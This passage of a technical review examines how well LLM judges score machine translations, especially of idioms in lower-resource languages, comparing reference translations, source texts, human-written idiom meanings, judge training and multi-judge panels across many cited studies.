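GPT-3.5 did best when given the reference but not the source. Huang and colleagues measured each input's contribution by its Shapley value, which here is the average of the changes in correlation from adding that input with and without the other one present. For Chinese into English, adding the source changed the correlation by −0.008 when GPT-3.5 had only the candidate translation and by −0.012 when it also had the reference, so the source's Shapley value is −0.010. The reference's Shapley value is 0.056.

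The source looks more useful for comparing whole systems. Its Shapley value there was 0.051, close to the reference's 0.066, because it helped a lot when the judge had no reference. The finding that the source can do harm applies mainly to single segments and to prompts that already include a reference.

GPT-3.5 also ranked about three quarters of the system pairs correctly when given only the candidate translations. Huang and colleagues attribute this to fluency, since systems that produce fluent text tend to translate accurately. Fluency may also explain some of a judge's agreement with people in any reference-free test.

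Even a judge that reads the source language well may use the source text poorly. Huang and colleagues gave judges 50 English-to-German translations with obvious errors, such as a wrong number or name, along with the English source but no reference. Llama-2-70B marked the whole error in 75 percent of the translations and GPT-3.5 in 55 percent, but both also marked many words outside the error.

#### Sources in Estonian, Nepali and Sinhala

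*What do Large Language Models Need for Machine Translation Evaluation?* (Qian, Sindhujan and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar comparison on eight language pairs, including three with a lower-resource source language. OpenChat-3.5 usually did best of the six open models tested, and the table gives its Spearman correlations with human ratings.

| Translation | Source only | Reference only | Both |
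|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian into English | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Nepali into English | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Sinhala into English | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Romanian into English | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Russian into English | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| English into Marathi | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| English into German | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| English into Chinese | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.40 |

For the three lower-resource source languages, giving OpenChat a reference translation along with the source text raised its correlation by 0.16 to 0.22. The other five models mostly improved too, and only one of the 18 model-language pairs, Gemma-7B on Nepali, did worse with the reference added.

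The references may have been unusually helpful. Qian and colleagues describe them as post-edited, meaning that people corrected a machine translation instead of translating from scratch. If they corrected the same translations that the judges later scored, the number of changes they made to each one is a good measure of its quality.

The source also helped when the judge already had a reference, which contradicts the results for GPT-3.5. The gain was largest for Sinhala (0.18), although OpenChat is probably worse at Sinhala than at Estonian. If the gain came from understanding the source, we would expect a larger gain for Estonian than for Sinhala.

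The form of the prompt may be part of the explanation. Without the source, Qwen1.5-14B failed to return a score for 268 of the 761 Nepali translations, compared with 33 when it had both texts. Qian and colleagues excluded these failures, so the model's correlations with and without the source are based on different sets of translations. OpenChat failed on only 25 Nepali translations without the source and none with both texts, so missing scores alone probably don't explain its gain.

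We also don't know how much of the 0.38 for Nepali with the source alone comes from reading Nepali. Qian and colleagues did not test the judge with only the candidate translation, so fluency could account for some or most of it.

OpenChat did worse with more elaborate prompts. When it had to analyse the differences between the translation and the reference before scoring, its correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.52 for Nepali and from 0.60 to 0.51 for Sinhala. Adding five example translations with human scores to the prompt lowered it further, to 0.46 and 0.43. TransQuest, a metric trained on human ratings of these language pairs, reached 0.80 and 0.72 without a reference.

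### Smaller gains in 2026

Two studies tested newer judges with and without references. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-nano to score translations of sentences from novels. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (Merx, Vylomova and Cohn, 2026) used Gemini-3-Flash to score translations meant for a particular audience, such as a message to a close friend.

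| | GPT-5-nano | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Sentences with culture-specific terms, from novels | Conversations, social media, how-to articles, stories and other texts |
| Source languages | Chinese, English, Japanese, Russian, Spanish | English |
| Target languages | Chinese, English, Japanese, Russian, Spanish | French, Indonesian, Javanese, Khmer, Ukrainian |
| Human raters | Two for each direction | One for each language |
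| Effect of a reference | Kendall rose by 0.02 to 0.05 | Pearson changed by less than 0.07, with no consistent pattern |

Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5-nano rate five qualities separately. A reference helped most with fidelity (how well the literal content survives), raising the Kendall correlation from 0.41 to 0.46. It helped least with naturalness, which doesn't depend on the source, raising the correlation from 0.45 to 0.47.

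The improvement that Yuan and colleagues call substantial is modest in practical terms. If there are no ties, a rise of 0.05 in Kendall's tau means that the judge orders two or three more pairs in every hundred as people do. Merx and colleagues conclude that references made no material difference, although their limit of 0.07 is larger than any gain that Yuan and colleagues report. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the studies' descriptions differ more than their numbers do.

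The remaining difference may come partly from the source language. Gemini-3-Flash always had an English source, which already supplied the meaning the translation should convey. Khmer and Javanese were target languages, so a reference gave the model another text to read in the same language as the translation. Without references, its Pearson correlation with the human rater was 0.73 for Khmer and 0.74 for Javanese, compared with 0.87 for French. Similarly, in the African results described earlier, which were also for translation out of well-resourced languages, a reference raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average correlation by only 0.03.

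How much a reference helps may depend on the text too. One example from Yuan and colleagues is the Chinese sentence 他走了十里路, "He walked ten *li*" (about five kilometres). A reference that gives the distance in kilometres lets a judge reject "He ran ten miles" even if it can't convert *li* to kilometres. An everyday message between friends may contain nothing for which a strong model needs a reference.

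The judges also differed in strength. GPT-5-nano is the smallest model in its family, so it probably had more to gain from help. Neither study tested a lower-resource source language. The larger gains for Nepali and Sinhala come from older, weaker judges, so it isn't clear how much a reference would help a current judge with these languages.

#### Proverbs in film subtitles

A reference doesn't guarantee a reliable verdict. In *Proverbs Run in Pairs*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini compare translations of film subtitles containing proverbs. The judge received a reference and the surrounding lines, and chose the better translation or declared a tie. The sources were in English, German and Chinese.

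The judge's preferences generally matched COMET's, but a larger difference in COMET scores did not always come with a higher win rate. Wang and colleagues conclude that such judges are unreliable and that theirs did not solve the problems of older metrics. Their evidence is weak because they did not compare the judge's choices with human ones. They also consider COMET unreliable for proverbs, so when the two disagree, the judge may be right.

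### What a reference can get wrong

A reference is only one of many possible good translations. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the reference is "Distance determines the stamina of a horse." COMET gave "Distance reveals the strength of a horse" a score of 83 but "A long journey reveals the strength of a horse" only 72, though they mean the same thing. An LLM judge may be better than COMET at recognising when different wordings mean the same thing, but it also has to decide which differences matter.

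A reference can also be unsuitable for the audience. When Merx and colleagues told the translating models who the reader was, Gemini-3-Flash gave the translations higher scores, but scores from XCOMET, a trained metric that also used the references, fell by 0.014 to 0.049 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two disagreed most on informal text. Merx and colleagues suspect this is partly because the references were rather formal.

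Grammar can force a translator to add information. A French translation of "My friend is tired" will normally indicate whether the friend is a man (*mon ami est fatigué*) or a woman (*mon amie est fatiguée*). If the reference and the candidate use different forms, a judge that compares only the French texts will wrongly find a contradiction.

Some references are wrong. If the reference translator also misunderstood the Korean idiom and wrote "tread carefully", a judge that follows the reference will reward a candidate with the same mistake and penalise the correct one.

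References may also influence human raters. Fomicheva and Specia found in 2016 that raters who worked without the source were influenced by the reference they saw, but Ma and colleagues re-examined the question in 2017 and found no significant evidence of this.

### Should the source have the final word?

Gain and colleagues argue that a reference can help show what the source means but shouldn't overrule it. They also point out that including the source in the input doesn't ensure that a scorer uses it.

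They devised a test of how much a scorer relies on each text:

1. Score a good translation with its own source and reference.
2. Replace the source with an unrelated one from the same language pair and score the translation again.
3. Restore the original source, replace the reference with an unrelated one, and score it a third time.

If the judge gives the source priority over the reference, the second score should be much lower than the first, because the translation no longer matches its source. The third score should change less, since the translation is still correct.

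Gain and colleagues applied the test to three trained metrics, using 6,902 examples in fourteen directions between English and other well-resourced languages. These are the average scores for German into English. Higher scores are better for COMET and XCOMET, but lower scores are better for MetricX.

| Metric | Correct texts | Wrong source | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
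| XCOMET-XXL | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL | 3.2 | 9.7 | 16.7 |

COMET's score fell by 0.04 with the wrong source and by 0.46 with the wrong reference. Over all fourteen translation directions, the wrong reference lowered the score about ten times as much as the wrong source. The ratio was 1.5 for XCOMET and 1.3 for MetricX, so a metric that receives both texts doesn't have to depend heavily on the reference.

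MetricX relied more on the reference than on the source when scoring translations into English, with a ratio of 1.7, but relied about equally on both when scoring translations out of English. Gain and colleagues mention that it may depend more on whichever text is in English, but note that their data can't confirm this because every direction they tested had English on one side.

A large drop when the scorer is given the wrong source is only weak evidence that it understands the source language. An unrelated sentence usually has different names and numbers, so a scorer could detect the mismatch without understanding much of the language. Such a scorer might still miss a mistranslated idiom. Gain and colleagues themselves warn that a scorer can react to a change in the source without understanding it.

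#### What this means for judges

Gain and colleagues did not run their test on prompted judges. Their argument about judges relies on earlier studies, mainly the finding that GPT-3.5 agreed with people slightly less often when it received the source as well as the reference. They interpret this as a weakness of the judge, which is better at comparing texts in one language than across languages. Leaving out the source might improve correlation with human judgments, but it would remove the evidence needed to decide whether a translation is adequate. They suggest that a judge could assess the candidate against the source before seeing the reference.

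A judge that can't read the source gains little from an instruction to rely on it. Suppose a judge wrongly thinks that a Korean idiom means "tread carefully". It will first give the correct translation a low score. It then sees the reference, which is its best available evidence of what the Korean means because it was written by someone who can read it. This gives the judge a chance to correct the score, but a prompt that gives the source priority may encourage it to keep the wrong one.

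This reply leaves the definition of adequacy intact. The Korean sentence still determines which translation is right, and Gain and colleagues could answer that a judge that can't read it shouldn't be assessing adequacy. But people who work with Nepali or Sinhala may have no better judge. In the experiments by Qian and colleagues, most judges did best on these languages when given both the source and the reference, which is a practical reason to keep the source in the prompt even when the judge relies mostly on the reference.

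### When the judge overrules the reference

The reply assumes that the judge will accept the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found that judges don't always do so. They studied question answering, not translation. The judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to decide whether the candidate was correct according to the reference.

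Lee and colleagues then replaced the correct references with wrong ones, either plausible or random. In one example, the correct answer is the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon. The plausible replacement is another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, and the random one is Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. If the reference is Lehmann, the judge should accept a candidate that names Lehmann and reject one that names Buffon.

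The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy two of the thirteen judges lost when the reference was wrong.

| Questions | GPT-4o, random | GPT-4o, plausible | GPT-5, random | GPT-5, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open (general knowledge) | 37.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| SciQ (science) | 48.7 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| PopQA (mostly "who" questions) | 27.1 | 10.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| FreshQA (includes changing facts) | 32.8 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 0.3 |

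The judges' most common error was rejecting a candidate that matched the wrong reference. Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of current judges, but it barely affected GPT-5. Training a model to reason also helped. Qwen-3-30B lost 49 points on science questions with random replacements, while its reasoning version lost 14.

Prompting was less effective. With random replacements, more direct instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss on general-knowledge questions from 37 points to 23. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the loss with plausible replacements, but with random ones it raised the loss on science questions from 49 points to 66. The extra reasoning seems to have produced more arguments against absurd references.

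#### Strong and weak knowledge

How readily a judge followed the reference depended on how well it seemed to know the subject. The losses were small for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly, and larger for facts that never change. They were also larger when the replacement was a famous person rather than an obscure one.

These wrong references contradicted answers that the judges had right. When a judge misunderstands an idiom, however, the reference is right and the judge's own knowledge is wrong. In another experiment, which is closer to this case, Lee and colleagues took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and used its own wrong answers as the references. The judge's accuracy was almost the same as with the correct references.

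Lee and colleagues conclude that judges follow a reference when it agrees with their own answer. But their judges also followed a correct reference about as well as one that repeated the judges' own mistake. That is encouraging for translation, although a judge may be less likely to give up a literal reading of an idiom, since the wording seems to support it.

### Weak knowledge and mistaken knowledge

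A judge can rely too much on the reference for one sentence and too little for the next. If it doesn't know what an idiom means, it has no grounds for questioning the reference, so it will accept the translator's mistakes and may penalise good alternatives. Relying on a faulty reference can make its judgments less accurate, as Krumdick and colleagues found when GPT-4o used its own wrong answers as references.

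If the judge assigns a specific but wrong meaning to the source, it may reject a correct reference. Some disagreement is still useful, because a judge that accepts every reference can't catch a bad one. How much is useful depends on whether the judge or the human translator is wrong more often.

Suppose a judge scores translations of 200 sentences, each with a different idiom. It has the right meaning for 120 of the idioms, no meaning for 40 and a wrong meaning for the other 40. Assume that its verdict is wrong whenever it relies on a wrong meaning, that half its guesses are right, and that wrong references are spread evenly across the three groups.

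| What the judge relies on | Wrong verdicts if 5% of references are wrong | Wrong verdicts if 30% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always the reference | 10 | 60 |
| Its own meaning if it has one, otherwise the reference | 42 | 52 |
| Its own meaning if it has one, otherwise a guess | 60 | 60 |

When the references are good, this judge does much better if it always follows them. If *p* is the share of references that are wrong, a judge that always follows them gives 200*p* wrong verdicts. A judge that prefers its own meanings gives 40 + 40*p*, because it gets the 40 idioms it misunderstands wrong and relies on the reference for the 40 it doesn't know. The two totals are equal when *p* is 25 percent.

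A more knowledgeable judge should prefer its own meanings to the reference even when fewer of the references are wrong. If it has a mistaken meaning for only 4 idioms and still does not know 40, preferring its own meanings produces 4 + 40*p* wrong verdicts. When more than 2.5 percent of the references are wrong, this judge does better than one that always follows the reference.

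## How much does a human-written meaning help?

A reference translation shows the judge one good way to translate the whole sentence. A reference meaning explains a single expression in the source, and the judge must still decide whether the candidate conveys it. The table shows what the two prompts would contain for the Korean sentence about the youngest child. The right-hand column follows the prompt that Kim and colleagues used.

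| Part of the prompt | With a reference translation | With a reference meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Korean sentence | 우리 막내가 걸음발을 타기 시작해서 온 집 안이 웃음바다가 되었다. | The same |
| Idiom | None | 걸음발 타다 |
| Human help | Our youngest started to walk, and the whole house filled with laughter. | 어린아이가 처음으로 걸음걸이를 익히다. (A young child learns to walk for the first time.) |
| Translation to score | The baby began toddling, and the whole family burst out laughing. | The same |

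A judge that follows the reference translation too closely might mark down "toddling" because the reference has "walk". The reference meaning favours neither word. The same meaning can also be used for every sentence that contains the idiom in that sense, while each sentence needs its own reference translation.

But the meaning covers only the idiom. If a candidate begins "Our eldest started to walk", a judge with the reference translation can see the mistake, while a judge with only the meaning must know that 막내 is the youngest child. The sentence also contains a second figurative expression, 웃음바다 ("a sea of laughter"), which the meaning doesn't explain. A reference meaning is therefore useful to a judge that reads the source language fairly well but doesn't know a particular idiom. It helps much less if the judge can barely read the language, especially when the meaning is in Korean too,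 as it is in MIDAS.

### The MIDAS judge experiment

Kim and colleagues tested how a reference meaning affected GPT-4o's scores in two tasks with Korean and Turkish idioms. In the first, Qwen2.5-32B and Aya-Expanse-32B wrote a Korean or Turkish sentence to illustrate each idiom. In the second, the same models translated an example sentence from MIDAS into English, so the weaker language was the source. GPT-4o scored each result from 1 to 3 for how well it conveyed the idiom's meaning, once with the MIDAS meaning in the prompt and once without. The table shows how closely its scores followed human ones.

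| Task | Meaning given to the judge | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | No | 0.453 | 0.449 | 0.403 |
| Translation | Yes | 0.671 | 0.672 | 0.615 |
| Illustrative sentence | No | 0.110 | 0.125 | 0.118 |
| Illustrative sentence | Yes | 0.784 | 0.781 | 0.739 |

The square of a Pearson correlation is the share of the variation in one set of scores that a linear fit to the other set explains. Providing a human-written meaning raised that share from 21 to 45 percent for translation and from 1 to 61 percent for illustrative sentences. Without the meaning, GPT-4o's scores for illustrative sentences were almost unrelated to people's scores.

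The experiment covered between 982 and 1,417 idioms for each model and language. Kim and colleagues don't report how many outputs people scored or who the raters were, and they give one figure for Korean and Turkish together, so we can't calculate a margin of error or tell which language gained more.

#### Idioms that the translators had failed

Kim and colleagues used only idioms that the model doing the task got wrong in all three versions of the multiple-choice question. These idioms are probably harder than average for GPT-4o too, which would make the gain larger.

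We can estimate how much the choice of idioms might matter. GPT-4o failed the question on about 890 of the 3,706 Korean idioms that have example sentences, or 24 percent. Qwen2.5-32B gave three wrong answers on 1,068 of the 3,706. GPT-4o's failure rate on those 1,068 idioms would be 24 percent if the two models' failures were unrelated, and 84 percent if all of GPT-4o's failures were among them. The true rate is probably somewhere in between, so the judge needed more help here than it would with a random selection of idioms.

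The translations may also have enlarged the gain. The translating models always received a meaning, taken from MIDAS in one setting and written by GPT-4o in the other. When GPT-4o's meaning was wrong, a model that followed it produced a wrong translation. As the judge, GPT-4o would tend to approve that translation unless it was given the MIDAS meaning. A judge scoring translations from an unrelated system might gain less.

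Marmonier and colleagues found that newer and larger models tend to show less literality bias, so a current judge might also gain less from a human-written meaning than GPT-4o did.

#### Why the two tasks differ

A model that misunderstands an idiom writes a sentence that fits its misunderstanding. For example, Aya-Expanse's sentence about a woman stepping carefully around snow makes sense if 걸음발 타다 means "tread carefully". Because the context supports the wrong meaning, a judge that doesn't know the idiom has no reason to mark the sentence wrong.

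In the translation task, the source sentence uses the idiom correctly, so the context gives clues to the right meaning. GPT-4o did much better on the multiple-choice questions when it was given an example sentence, which suggests that it can use such clues. The English translation also gives a possible meaning, which the judge can check against the rest of the sentence. GPT-4o therefore already had more evidence of the idiom's meaning, so it had less to gain from the reference meaning.

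The illustrative sentences probably also varied more in quality, which raises the correlation, because the models wrote some of them without any meaning.

Even with the meaning, the correlation for translation was only 0.671. The scale may be part of the reason. A translation gets 2 points if it conveys the basic meaning with minor imperfections, and 3 if it also captures the context and cultural nuances. Two careful people could easily disagree about whether "Our youngest started to walk" deserves a 2 or a 3, which limits how closely any judge can match their scores. GPT-4o may also have disregarded some of the meanings, as judges sometimes disregard reference answers.

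### Meanings written by a model

Human-written meanings are scarce, so some researchers have a language model write them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Translate Meanings, Not Just Words*, did this to build IdiomKB, which gives meanings for 8,643 Chinese, 3,990 English and 270 Japanese idioms. ChatGPT wrote the best ones. On a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 3 (perfect), people rated its Chinese meanings for 100 Chinese idioms at 2.92 on average, which allows for between four and eight flawed meanings. ChatGPT was trained on a great deal of Chinese, so its meanings for Korean or Sinhala idioms could be much worse.

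Language models also shortened many of the MIDAS definitions, but they were given the existing definitions without the idioms, so they couldn't replace a definition with a guess at the idiom's meaning.

Li and colleagues built IdiomKB to help small models translate idioms, and they used GPT-4 to judge the translations. Their judging prompt, which *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* still used in 2026, does not include the idiom's meaning. Kim and colleagues added a line for it.

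GPT-4 did well without being given a human-written meaning. Its Pearson correlation with human scores was 0.69 for Chinese into English, 0.67 for Japanese into English and 0.79 for English into Chinese. The first two figures are about as high as the 0.671 that GPT-4o reached for Korean and Turkish when given a meaning. GPT-4 may have already known most of these idioms. But the test set was small and contained equal numbers of translations at each of the three scores, which also raises the correlation.

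#### Circular help

If GPT-4o misinterprets the idiom 걸음발 타다 as "tread carefully" and then judges translations using its own written definition, the prompt will repeat the mistake instead of correcting it.

Li and colleagues saw a similar effect in translation. The table below shows GPT-4's average scores, from 1 to 3, for translations by a 6.7-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT.

| Meaning given to the translator | Chinese into English | Japanese into English |
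|---|---|---|
| None | 1.66 | 1.34 |
| InstructGPT's own | 1.69 | 1.35 |
| ChatGPT's | 2.08 | 1.64 |

The meanings InstructGPT generated itself made almost no difference, while ChatGPT's helped because ChatGPT could interpret idioms that the smaller model couldn't. A judge could gain from a stronger model's meanings in the same way, but it would repeat that model's mistakes. If the translator and the judge receive the same wrong meaning, the translator will follow it and the judge will give the translation full marks.

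GPT-4 scored the translations in the table without human meanings, so it may have rewarded some that repeated ChatGPT's mistakes.

The language the meaning is written in may matter too. InstructGPT translated better when the meaning was in the target language. A judge that knows little Korean might likewise do better with an English meaning than a Korean one, but neither study tested this.

### Persian and Vietnamese idioms

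Two other studies report good agreement between judges and people on idioms, but neither isolates the effect of a human-written meaning.

Rezaeimanesh, Hosseini and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *A Comparative Study of LLMs, NMT Models, and Their Combination*, collected about 2,200 Persian idioms with their meanings but didn't give the meanings to their judge, GPT-4o, which had to answer yes or no to whether each translation rendered the idiom correctly. For Persian into English, where the weaker language is the source, GPT-4o also received a human reference translation, which improved its agreement with people. For English into Persian, a reference made it too strict, and it accepted only translations that closely resembled the reference. A reference meaning should avoid that problem because it doesn't prescribe wording.

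Three native Persian speakers judged 100 sentences from each of seven sets of translations in each direction. The Spearman correlation between their results and GPT-4o's was 0.79 for Persian into English and 0.88 for English into Persian. Each correlation is based on only seven pairs of averages. For Persian into English, the set that the speakers considered best came third in GPT-4o's ranking.

GPT-4o agreed with a human rater on 71 percent of individual Persian-to-English translations and 76 percent of English-to-Persian ones, while two human raters agreed with each other on 73 and 81 percent. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is a reliable judge of idiom translation. But people accepted only about 36 percent of the Persian-to-English translations, so a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with them about 64 percent of the time.

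The Vietnamese study, *VIVID* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), had GPT-4.1 score explanations of idioms instead of translations. GPT-4o wrote explanations of 200 idioms and proverbs in Vietnamese, and two native speakers rated the explanations from 0 to 5. GPT-4.1 then scored the same explanations with four prompts.

| Prompt | Average score | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.47 | |
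| Score only | 3.40 | 0.774 |
| Scored examples | 3.44 | 0.783 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 3.70 | 0.786 |
| Separate criteria | 3.49 | 0.792 |

With the separate-criteria prompt, the judge is given a human-written explanation and scores how closely the new one matches it in meaning, nuance, clarity and completeness. If the core meaning gets 0, the overall score must also be 0, so good writing can't raise the overall score of a wrong explanation. This rule addresses the weakness that the Igbo study found.

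The form of the prompt made little difference, however. If kappa counts only exact matches, the gap between 0.774 and 0.792 comes from at most about four of the 200 explanations. The effect of the human explanation is also unclear, because Do and colleagues describe the simplest prompt as giving the judge "only the explanation" to score. If that prompt included no human explanation, adding one hardly helped, but if all four prompts included one, the experiment compares only different ways of using it.

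The 200 idioms may also have been unusually easy. With the separate-criteria prompt, GPT-4.1 gave GPT-4o's explanations an average score of 3.49 on this sample but 2.46 on the full set of 1,636 idioms and proverbs.

### Scores with and without the meaning

Anyone with a list of meanings can look for gaps in a judge's knowledge by having the judge score the same translations twice, once without the meanings and once with them. This requires no human ratings.

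Suppose the judge gives "Our youngest started to walk" 1 point without the meaning and 3 with it, while "Our youngest started to tread carefully" falls from 3 to 1. The judge almost certainly misread the idiom the first time. The two scores average 2 both times, so the user has to compare each translation's scores separately. Scores can also vary by chance, so it helps to run the prompt without the meaning twice and see how much they change.

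If the score changes after the judge is given a human-written meaning, the judge may never have learned the idiom, or it may have learned the meaning but failed to apply it. A multiple-choice question on the same idiom helps to separate these cases.

| Multiple-choice question | Score after adding the meaning | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Changes | The judge didn't know the idiom |
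| Right | Changes | It recognised the meaning but didn't use it, or it guessed the answer |
| Wrong | Stays the same | The context gave the meaning away, the first score was lucky, or the judge ignored the meaning |
| Right | Stays the same | It probably knew the idiom |

To test whether a judge ignores meanings, the user can give it a deliberately wrong one for an idiom it doesn't know. If the scores still don't change, the judge isn't using the meanings, and stable scores are not evidence of what it knows.

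### Finding and writing the right meaning

Before a judge can use an idiom's meaning, someone has to notice the idiom and look it up. The dictionary form 걸음발 타다 appears in the example sentence as 걸음발을 타기, with an added particle and a different verb ending, so a search for the exact dictionary form would miss it. Li and colleagues avoided this step by using sentences in which the idiom was already marked.

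Many idioms have more than one sense. MIDAS lists each sense separately, which adds 1,357 entries for Korean and 2,307 for Turkish. The judge may reject a correct translation if the prompt contains the wrong sense, or if it contains an idiomatic meaning when the writer used the phrase literally.

Even a single sense of an expression may need different translations in different contexts. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues give the example of "keep at bay", which can mean controlling an infection or keeping wolves away. A short definition can also leave out the tone. The Vietnamese expression *tốt mẽ khoe màu* mocks superficial people, but models often interpret it as advice to be humble. Do and colleagues found irony, sarcasm or a similar nuance in 47 percent of their idioms and proverbs, so a meaning that omits the speaker's attitude may not give the judge enough information.

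Some entries will be wrong, and a faulty meaning affects every sentence with that idiom, whereas a faulty reference translation affects only one sentence. For at least some languages, the MIDAS entries were checked too quickly for anyone to verify thousands of definitions carefully. Work on the Turkish part took five hours, or about 1.3 seconds per idiom, and work on the Arabic part took eleven hours, or about five seconds per idiom.

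These times also show that people can write meanings quickly when a good dictionary exists. Without one, people who know the language have to write each meaning from scratch, and the languages that judges are weakest in often have the fewest such resources.

*Beyond Literal Mapping* (2026) describes a judge that searches for meanings instead. Before scoring, it must look up any slang or idioms in the source that its stored notes don't already explain. It must also search for any term that the scoring step flags as possibly unfamiliar. This could reduce the need for human-written meanings, but the judge still has to recognize an idiom as one. If it interprets 걸음발을 타기 as an ordinary description of careful walking, it may never look the phrase up.

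## Can further training, several judges or selective human review make up for the gap?

Reference translations and written meanings help a judge only with the sentences and expressions they cover. Other remedies apply more widely. A developer can train the judge further, a user can combine several judges, or an expert can check only the translations most likely to be wrong.

### Training the judge

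Further training can teach a model more of a language or teach it how to score. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2026) compared the two for English, Spanish and Basque. The judge received a question and an answer, and scored the answer from 1 to 5 using a scoring guide and a good answer for comparison. The task was general text evaluation and involved no source text, so the results apply to translation only by analogy.

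The researchers had language models translate 100,000 scored English examples into Spanish and Basque. They tested the trained judges on RECON, a set of 500 items for which GPT-4o wrote answers meant to deserve particular scores. Correlations on this test therefore measure agreement with those intended scores, not with human judgments.

Translating the scoring guide made the judges perform worse. When tested with an English guide, judges trained with the guide in English reached a correlation of 0.73, while those trained on fully translated examples reached 0.56. The researchers kept the guide in English for the remaining tests. The table gives average Pearson correlations for three models with 8 billion parameters.

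| Language of the training examples | English test | Spanish test | Basque test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training as a judge | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Spanish | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Basque | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| All three | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

Training on English examples alone raised the Basque correlation from 0.57 to 0.64. Those examples contain no Basque, so the judges must have learned something about scoring rather than about Basque. Training on all three languages gave the best results in Spanish and Basque but lowered the English result from 0.84 to 0.79.

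Further training in Basque helped more than learning to score from Basque examples. Latxa is a version of Llama that its developers trained further for Basque. Latxa-8B learned to score from English examples and reached 0.76 on the Basque test, while the ordinary Llama-8B learned from Basque examples and reached 0.72. The comparison may favour Latxa because a larger Latxa model produced the Basque translations, although professional translators corrected the test set.

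Using a larger model can make up for not training it as a judge. Without such training, Llama scored 0.39 in Basque with 8 billion parameters and 0.73 with 70 billion, which fits the earlier finding that larger models usually judge idioms better. After training on all three languages, the gap almost closed, with the smaller model scoring 0.73 and the larger 0.77.

#### When the training examples don't match the task

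The gains depended on training examples that resembled the test. Zubiaga and colleagues also used FLASK, a set of 2,000 answers that people had scored in English, and translated it by machine. On this set, the same training lowered the 70-billion-parameter Latxa's correlation from 0.59 to 0.44 in English, from 0.48 to 0.35 in Spanish and from 0.42 to 0.34 in Basque. Another table in the paper gives the untrained Basque figure as 0.37, so the loss there may be small. The 8-billion-parameter version improved, but only to 0.31 in Basque, below the untrained larger model.

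With each round of training, the larger model gave more answers the top score. Its scores for conciseness and readability followed human scores slightly more closely, but its scores for factual accuracy and logic followed them less closely. A judge with gaps in its knowledge is already more reliable on style than on content, so this kind of training could make its main weakness worse.

For translation, the closest match is a set of human ratings for the same language pair. Without such ratings, SSA-COMET did badly on Emakhuwa. Similarly, when Metzger tried a small version of CometKiwi on translations from Pali, it ranked them almost at random.

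### Combining several judges

Averaging reduces errors that vary from one score to the next. If one judge happens to be too harsh and another too generous, their errors partly cancel out. This is why agreement in M-GATE was higher for average scores than for single ones.

Averaging several judges' scores doesn't remove errors that all the judges share. Feng and colleagues make this point about grading answers to factual questions. Their development data included 26 correct answers that were marked wrong because the list of reference answers was incomplete. Judges that saw only the list gave these answers average scores between 0.29 and 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaging those judges would have left the scores just as low. Judges that also received facts retrieved from outside sources gave averages between 0.65 and 0.78, because they had information that the list lacked.

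#### Three judges that are each right 70 percent of the time

Suppose three judges each decide whether a translation is acceptable, and each is right 70 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³, or 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4 percent of the time. If the judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70 percent of the time, the same as a single judge.

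Other patterns are possible:

| How the judges' mistakes fall | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| No two judges are wrong about the same translation | 100% |
| Mistakes are independent | 78.4% |
| All three make the same mistakes | 70% |
| Exactly two judges share every mistake | 55% |

In the last row, the three judges make a total of 90 mistakes per 100 translations. Two judges share each mistake, so the majority is wrong on 45 of the 100 translations. A panel can therefore do worse than any of its members.

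A majority vote among independent judges is less accurate than a single judge when each is more likely to be wrong than right. If each of three judges has a 40 percent chance of being right about translations of a difficult idiom, the majority is right 35.2 percent of the time. If all three read 걸음발 타다 as "tread carefully", they may unanimously reject the correct translation, "Our youngest started to walk".

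#### How much judges' errors overlap

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap for nine models from seven families. The models read pairs of English sentences, not translations, and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people.

A majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0 percent of the time, practically the same as the best single judge (71.8 percent). It would have been right about 94 percent of the time if the judges' errors had been independent. On three other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong on about 9 percent of the items. Some of those mistakes are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree.

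A formula from survey statistics converts the overlap into a number of independent votes. With *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the number is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Here *r* was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same *r* could never raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

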